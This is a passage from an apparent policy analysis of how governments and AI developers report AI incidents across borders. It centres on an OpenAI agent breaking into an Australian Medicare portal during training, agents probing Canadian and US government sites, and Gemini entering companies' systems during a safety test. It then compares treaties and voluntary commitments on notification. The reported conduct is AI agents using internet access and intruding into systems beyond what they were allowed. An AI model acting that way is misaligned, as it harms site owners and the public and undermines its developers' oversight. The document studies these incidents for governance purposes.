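Altman's meeting on 1 September with Marles, the second most senior member of the government, is harder to excuse because OpenAI's security team had known for about three weeks by then. Altman may not have known himself. If so, OpenAI had no working way for its security team to inform its chief executive, and an agreement that relied on him to warn governments would have failed for the same reason.

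The Australian government was also slow, though less so. The email went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of it about nine days after it arrived, and the agency took twelve days to ask for details, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first message. The choice of inbox explains some of the delay, because staff checked it once a day and had no reason to expect news for the prime minister there. But a weekend passed before they began to validate the report, and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which should understand such an event better than most agencies, was among the last to know.

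Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister for technology, told ABC that incident reports must be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report failed on these counts (The Insider, *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*). The more complete a report has to be, the later it will arrive, unless the law allows instalments.

### What changed after the breach

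Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company now monitors training runs in real time, with an alarm for unintended internet use. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may find more old cases.

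There is some evidence that the change was real. KBC reports that in the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Most of the improvement must come from detection, because OpenAI wasn't looking for hacks in June and so could not have reported one that quickly. This is also a single case from the week before a hostile hearing, so it may make OpenAI look better than usual.

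OpenAI's review also found activity on the websites of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, IT-Online reports. With four bodies under three governments to notify, a company's security staff need a common format and a list of addresses. Otherwise they have to find the right inbox each time.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar intrusions into Australian government websites, and its head of safeguards told the inquiry that it had found none. A negative result like this takes little effort to share and is useful because an agency can stop worrying about that laboratory, though the government has to take the company's word for it. None of the agreements calls for sharing such results.

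Australia is now considering notification duties that the memoranda left out. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that the government ordered a rapid review of AI companies' notification and reporting duties and planned to pass a bill on AI safety standards in 2027. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". An Australian law would set out when OpenAI must notify the Australian government, but it would not require the government to warn anyone else.

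### Canada heard from researchers

On 28 May and 9 June, AI agents sent hundreds of requests to the website of Library and Archives Canada, including some apparent attempts to break in, which failed. The Canadian government learned of the requests on 28 September, 111 days after the second visit. The warning came from Transluce, an American non-profit laboratory, rather than from a developer or another government. Transluce had found the requests in the records of Portugal's national web archive.

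The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security responded the next day that nothing indicated government systems had been compromised. Transluce thought the tactics resembled earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but would not attribute these attempts to the company with confidence. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing, according to LBC's *Rogue AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website*.

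This was a near miss in the sense of the previous section, but it was still worth reporting, because in June the Canadian government could have looked for other visits while its logs were fresh. Under the existing agreements, members can share only what they already know, even in a case like this one, for which the agreements might seem best prepared. Canada belongs to the institutes' network and to the Five Eyes, and has had a partnership on AI safety with Britain since 2024. But the evidence was in a Portuguese archive, and outsiders who had time to look through it made the connection.

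In the same report, Transluce described a failed attempt in June to break into a US Department of Education service, and heavy but apparently lawful data collection from sites including those of the White House and the Navy. RTVI's *Канадский госсайт пытались взломать ИИ-агенты* says the researchers saw no sign that non-public information was accessed in any of the episodes. Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website* reports that OpenAI described the American activity as mostly routine tasks that had gone too far.

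Other developers were no faster to disclose incidents publicly. According to Mynavi News, Google acknowledged on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May. That was roughly four months after the test, though Google may have told the three companies earlier.

After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to the use of AI tools. Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattack on UK pensions system ‘enabled using AI,’ says Burnham* reports that the department will review the attack and share the lessons across the British government. Pension agencies in Canada and Australia could use the same lessons. Britain could promise to share them in the "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Burnham wants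 the G20 to agree during Britain's presidency next year.

### Four rules applied to the Medicare breach

If four of the rules described earlier had covered AI incidents and been in force on 18 June, all four would have been useless until about 12 August, when OpenAI had the facts. After that, their requirements would have differed a good deal.

| Rule | Who would have had to act | What they would have owed | When Australia would have heard |
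|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention | The United States | A short notice "forthwith", with details to follow | Mid-August, if OpenAI had told Washington at once |
| 24-hour health rule | The United States, Australia or both | A notice to a central body within 24 hours of assessing the event | Mid-August at the earliest: 48 hours to assess an urgent report and 24 to notify, once OpenAI had told Washington |
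| UK–Australia memorandum | Nobody | Nothing | No date |
| Paris Call | OpenAI | Notice of a serious incident, with no recipient named | No date |

Under the nuclear convention, the United States would have had the duty to notify, because a state is responsible for the activities of companies under its jurisdiction. The first notice needs only the nature, time and place of the event, which OpenAI could probably have supplied on the day it documented the breach. The notice would have gone to an Australian contact point available at all hours, avoiding the days the email spent in the wrong queue.

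The American government might not have heard from OpenAI, since the convention leaves each state to arrange such reporting. If it had heard, it would have judged for itself whether the event was serious enough to matter abroad. An official in Washington could have seen aggregate health statistics with no patient records and decided that the event didn't meet that threshold.

The health rule leaves less discretion. It has four questions, and a "yes" to any two makes an event notifiable. The Medicare breach did no serious harm to anyone's health or money, so the first answer is probably no. But the breach was certainly unusual, and it could easily have reached other countries, given that agents were trying a Canadian government site in the same weeks. Those two answers make it notifiable, regardless of whether other governments might have restricted trade in OpenAI's products.

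It is hard to say where the event took place, because the portal is in Australia but the model belonged to a US company. If the duty to notify had fallen on the United States, it should have been able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours and then notify within another 24. But neither period would have started until OpenAI reported the breach, so the company's month of investigation could still have come first. If the duty had fallen on Australia, the agency's confirmation of the weakness on 15 September might have started the notification period, with a notice due by the 16th. A central body could then have asked Canada to check its own websites twelve days before Transluce did.

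WHO's power to ask questions might have been more useful than the deadline. An equivalent body for AI could have read about the Hugging Face incident on 16 July and asked the American government whether the agents responsible had been anywhere else. The government would have had to send a first reply within 24 hours, even if only to say that OpenAI was checking. Australia could at least have started searching its logs in July.

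Under the memorandum between Britain and Australia, then less than a month old, sharing the information would have been welcome but not required, according to published accounts. The memorandum is between two institutes, neither of which had the information in August. If OpenAI had told the British institute, that institute could have told the Australian one, as far as its agreement with OpenAI allowed. After the Australian institute heard in September, it could have warned the British one so that it could check Britain's health statistics sites.

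The Paris Call is the only one of the four that addresses OpenAI, the company that knew about the break-in. OpenAI signed it in November, and an agent that breaks into a government portal fits the Call's description of "serious cyber and AI control incidents" well. But the Call sets no deadline, and Australia is not a signatory. OpenAI could have told the French government in August, emailed Services Australia in September as it did, and claimed to have complied.

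Australia endorsed the Call for Control, which calls for governments to take part in shared reporting of serious safety incidents. It launched in New York on 21 September, about two days after the prime minister's office learned of the breach and about two days before Albanese announced the breach in the same city. Two days is a reasonable time for a government to check its facts. The call provides no office to report to, so Australia could do little better than hold a press conference.

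## Whether non-binding commitments are kept

OpenAI's slow report to Australia broke no international agreement, because none required a faster one. The Medicare breach exposed a gap in the agreements, but it provides little evidence about whether governments and companies keep the promises they do make. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure that, mostly by scoring companies or countries on public evidence. Their results are easier to interpret if the reader understands why a government would sign an agreement it is free to ignore, and why it might comply anyway.

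### Why governments choose texts without legal force

In a 1991 article, *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, the political scientist Charles Lipson gave four reasons governments choose informal agreements: they are quick to conclude, don't need parliamentary ratification, are easy to change later, and attract less attention than treaties. The AI agreements support his point about speed. The institutes' network was running six months after the Seoul Statement of Intent, whereas nobody had ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty about nine months after it opened for signature.

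Lipson also argued that a non-binding agreement gives other states less reason to rely on a promise, because the state making it stakes its reputation less visibly than it would by signing a treaty. When a government prefers a memorandum, its partners can't always tell whether it wanted to move fast or to keep the option of backing out.

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treat legal force as a matter of degree. Agreements differ in how strongly they oblige, how precise their rules are, and how much power they give a third party such as a court to interpret and apply them. *Soft law* is weak on at least one of these. By that standard the Council of Europe convention is fairly soft even though it is a treaty, because "relevant and useful information" is imprecise and the Conference of the Parties cannot carry out inspections. Abbott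 and Snidal argue that governments give up less sovereignty under soft law, which helps when their interests differ or they are unsure what effects a rule will have.

Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer, two law professors, give a less obvious reason in their 2010 article *International Soft Law*. Punishment between states usually hurts both sides. Suppose Kenya withheld an incident report that it owed Britain under a binding agreement, and Britain retaliated by ending the exchange. Each country would lose the other's warnings. Harsher penalties deter more breaches, but they do more harm to both sides when a breach still happens. If breaches are likely anyway, perhaps because nobody is sure what counts as an incident, both governments may prefer a text with weaker penalties. Guzman and Meyer also expect states to choose soft law when they doubt that current rules will suit future conditions,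 which is a reasonable doubt about AI.

### How such a promise can change conduct

Sometimes the parties want a common approach and only need to agree on which one. Guzman and Meyer think a non-binding text is enough in these cases, because it gives everyone a *focal point*, an obvious choice that each expects the others to make. If Japan and Norway both use the OECD's 29 fields to describe incidents, Canada gains by using them too and has no reason to cheat. Admitting an embarrassing incident is different, because the government or company involved often does better by keeping quiet, whatever the others do. Non-binding texts should therefore work well for shared formats and test methods but poorly for disclosing bad news, and the institutes' network fits this pattern so far.

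Reciprocity can encourage institutes to share bad news, but only if each side can see what the other contributes. This is easy in a joint test, where the other participants notice if Kenya's ratings don't arrive, but much harder with warnings. If Canada's institute hears nothing from Australia's for six months, it cannot know whether the Australian institute has found nothing or is withholding something.

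Reputational pressure also depends on the public finding out about a breach. Stelling and colleagues cite research showing that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. OpenAI's conduct in Australia is consistent with this, since it apologised and reported its next intrusion much faster, but it did so after the public had learned of the earlier one. If a government kept a worrying test result from an ally, the public would be unlikely to find out.

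New offices may matter more than any of this. People hired by a government to test models have a budget, colleagues abroad and work in progress, and they tend to carry on after ministers lose interest. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes how the February 2025 summit turned from the caution of Bletchley to "boosterism". Five months later, the institutes still published the results of their third joint test.

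A non-binding agreement can also reassure people that something is allowed. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It lists four voluntary measures on internal controls and audits, which hardly go beyond what leading developers had already promised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which rivals might otherwise avoid for fear of competition law. A lawsuit already accuses four of the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. *AISN #83* suggests that the Accord might work as the legal waiver that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted for such talks. That may be too hopeful, because the president's signature suggests that his own officials won't object to the meetings but doesn't stop a private plaintiff from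 suing.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The most careful measurement concerns an earlier set of American promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed eight commitments to the Biden administration. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators, each a short passage from the original text, and gave every company a yes or no on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

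The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had had only five months to show progress.

Four of the indicators are about sharing information:

- All sixteen companies belonged to some forum for sharing, because all had joined a consortium run by the American AI safety institute.
- Nine shared information with other companies.
- Seven belonged to a forum that passed on information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum.
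- Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government.

Scores are lower for more demanding promises. A company can join a consortium just by signing up, but giving officials something the public doesn't have can lead to awkward questions. The researchers did not count selling AI to the government, testifying to Congress or answering an investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic qualified through their 2024 testing agreements with the American institute.

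On the same test, the count would now rise to four of sixteen, because Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed testing agreements with the institute in May 2026. xAI also signed, but it was never one of the sixteen. The newsletter Superintelligence reports that Microsoft reached a parallel agreement with the British institute on the same day. Google and Microsoft made their original promise in July 2023, so they took almost three years to keep it, unless they shared something privately before the May 2026 agreements.

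The average of 53% is less informative than these details, because some of the points were very easy to earn. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, but those that made no such products passed automatically. The eight that did make them scored 84%. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected.

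Other companies may have scored too low. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven in private and get no credit. This matters most for the protection of model weights, the parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on that, but a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. (The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The individual scores it describes fit 17%.)

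A different method gives some support to the finding on information sharing. Wang and colleagues recount that *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories, a year after they signed, what they had done. Six replied, and the magazine found real progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information.

### What became of the Seoul frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit was specific and had a deadline, and many companies kept it. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve published frameworks, so at least four of the sixteen original signatories had not published one.

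The frameworks' contents scored poorly on the assessment's 65 criteria, which were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young field. But a company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of known methods doesn't fully explain the low scores.

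These figures measure how much companies have promised, not whether they keep their promises. Cohere could follow its framework fully and still score 8%. The study's comparison of framework versions is more relevant to compliance, because it found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

The most serious example is the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blog post *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (gcoleman86, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's July safety index found the same retreat at several firms and gave no company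 more than a C plus. The post wrongly describes this as the industry grading itself, since the institute is an outside critic.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise or only changed one depends partly on the form of the commitment. A state that gives notice to leave the nuclear accident convention remains bound for another year, whereas a company can replace its policy within a day and immediately comply fully with the new version. Any score that compares conduct with the current text will not reflect that change.

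### Scores for governments

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has graded governments for decades on whether they keep their summit commitments, and a related group does the same for the G20. The researchers select some of the commitments from each summit and give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for non-compliance. They convert the average to a percentage, so a group in which every member partially complied scores 50%.

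This scoring method works tolerably for a promise to spend a certain sum by a certain date, but poorly for most of what the G7 and G20 have promised on AI, because a government that pledges to advance international discussion can get full marks by sending someone to the discussions. The method also doesn't account for changes in what each summit promises. According to Lawfare, the G7's concern with AI safety grew for some years, and leaders have since scaled it back in favour of talk about prosperity. A government could have scored well every year of that period while the group stopped promising anything about AI's dangers. A high percentage on AI pledges is therefore poor evidence that governments share more information than they used to.

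The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a newer assessment, directly covers arrangements for sharing. It examined 24 countries, including the United States, China and Ethiopia, using public information up to the end of August 2026. The conference is Chinese-led, and researchers from Beijing and Cambridge directed the work. The assessment placed each country in one of five tiers on 22 indicators and treated the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

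Fourteen countries had such arrangements for taking part in international bodies and standards work. Only seven had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and only six for reporting incidents and near misses. This gap is the clearest evidence so far that governments find it easier to take part in international meetings than to share information. Chinese AI companies contributed to the report, which might be a concern if it ranked countries, but it gives no country an overall score.

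For the indicator on cross-border sharing, the assessors looked for membership of an international emergency network, an information-sharing arrangement that covers AI, joint safety notices, and multinational exercises with an AI scenario. Australia would probably have satisfied at least two of these by the cutoff, since it had a memorandum with Britain and had joined the Five Eyes statement in June. It did not learn of the intrusion into its own Medicare portal through either one. Because a country can have such arrangements and still not receive information, the figure of seven may overstate how much sharing takes place.

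The figure may also be too low. The assessors recorded a "no" when they found no public evidence of an arrangement, but they acknowledge that one might still exist. Allies that exchange AI warnings through intelligence channels would leave no public evidence. This problem affects every measurement described here, especially those of threat intelligence sharing.

### Would the institutes have cooperated without the summits?

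Even a perfect record of compliance would not show that commitments change what states do. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most of their treaties largely because most treaties ask for little that the states would not have done anyway. A related problem is that governments choose which obligations to accept. Research had found that governments kept their currency rules more open after accepting a particular obligation to the International Monetary Fund. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein found that much of this apparent effect came from differences between the governments that accepted the obligation and those that did not.

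The scores for AI companies also don't show whether signing changed what the companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% on the White House commitments, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 did better than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already suited the commitments. They recommend that signatories report what they changed as a result of signing, which they were not required to do. It would also help to compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, which the study doesn't do.

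Sceptics have a strong case that governments would have cooperated without non-binding commitments. Rishi Sunak announced the British AI safety institute before the Bletchley summit. Britain and the United States had exchanged far more sensitive secrets for decades, and their institutes had obvious reasons to compare findings on the same few models. Their testing of unreleased models in 2024, the closest cooperation between governments, took place under a separate memorandum between the two countries. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but no comparable exchange followed between them. In 2023, a list of American allies would have been a better guide to which governments would later share test results than the list of signatories.

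The best argument on the other side begins with the summits, which give ministers a date by which they need something to announce. The United States used Bletchley to announce its own institute and said at once that it would work with the British one, as Fortune (2023) noted in an article that otherwise found few firm commitments. The argument is stronger still for countries outside the old alliances, because membership in the new network seems to have mattered more than an alliance in determining who took part in the joint tests. Kenya has no frontier developer and is not in the Five Eyes, yet its institute helped write and grade the tests. New Zealand, which belongs to the Five Eyes but not to the network, has no role in the published accounts of them.

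Two countries are a very small sample, and Kenya, which had not signed the Seoul Statement, owed its seat to a decision announced in Washington. Still, without the summits there would probably have been no group for Kenya to join. Most likely, Britain and the United States would have cooperated anyway, perhaps a little later, and the summits mainly changed who else took part. Wider participation has some value for testing models in ten languages, but less for urgent warnings, which the wider group hasn't visibly exchanged.

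Events after the Paris summit fit either account. The institutes kept operating after the summits' focus moved away from safety. This may be because the commitments had created institutes strong enough to outlast them, or because the institutes had never depended on the commitments.

### Money, machinery, consequences and specific promises

The title of Victorian News' *Why a decade of AI safety promises keep failing to bite* (2026) states a common complaint. One reply is that agreements work when they have funding, permanent institutions to carry them out, consequences for those who ignore them, and specific commitments. The AI agreements provide a rough test of each condition.

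Funding seems to produce what donors specify and little else. Britain provided a secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and the report continued to appear. The funding announced at the launch of the network of AI safety institutes was for research on AI-generated content and, unsurprisingly, did not lead to a warning system.

Permanent administrative arrangements help keep non-binding commitments going if they don't depend on good relations between ministers. The 2015 cyber agreement between the United States and China did depend on them. The OECD has permanent staff who run its questionnaire for AI companies every year, regardless of politics. But the questionnaire covers companies' procedures and not incidents, and running it reliably can't make up for that gap.

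The effect of penalties depends on which act they follow. South Africa faced travel bans for reporting Omicron, and a developer that discloses a flaw may have to withdraw its model. Both are penalties for reporting, so making them more severe would lead to fewer reports. A useful penalty would apply to failing to report, and it would have to outweigh the consequences of reporting. Damage to reputation rarely achieves this when the information stays secret, which is one reason to turn to law. Australia is moving in that direction, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has proposed mandatory AI safety rules. The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) carries academic comment on the proposal.

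The evidence that commitments are kept is strongest for specific ones. Companies did fairly well on the Seoul promise to publish a framework by a given date, but outsiders can't tell whether they have kept the promise to share more with their home governments "as appropriate". The Taipei Times (2025) complained that the 799-word Paris statement does almost nothing for safety, and it contains so few specific commitments that a government would struggle to break it.

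A former official makes the same point about the White House Accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The deadlines that the signatories accepted in December, such as the one for hiring an outside auditor by the end of the year, are a real improvement because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired one.

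Precise commitments can also be easy to keep, though. In the Accord, the companies said they "will" do only one thing, which is to meet regularly. That is specific but takes almost no effort. Drafters who want a good record of compliance can always get one by being precise about the commitments that are easy to keep.

It is also hard to know how much any of these features helps an agreement work. Governments put money, staff and precise language into the agreements they already care about, and would probably have kept those more often anyway. The nuclear accident convention has a precise list of facts to report and a permanent agency because states were frightened after Chernobyl, and that fear alone might have made them more willing to report accidents.

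Specific wording is nevertheless the easiest of the four to add, and reciprocity and reputation both depend on it. The members of the institutes' network could promise to exchange, every six months, the same simple counts of warnings that the Frontier Model Forum could safely publish. An institute that reported zero three times in a row would have to explain itself to the others. The counts would also give Canada, for example, at least some idea of what it meant when Australia sent no warnings.
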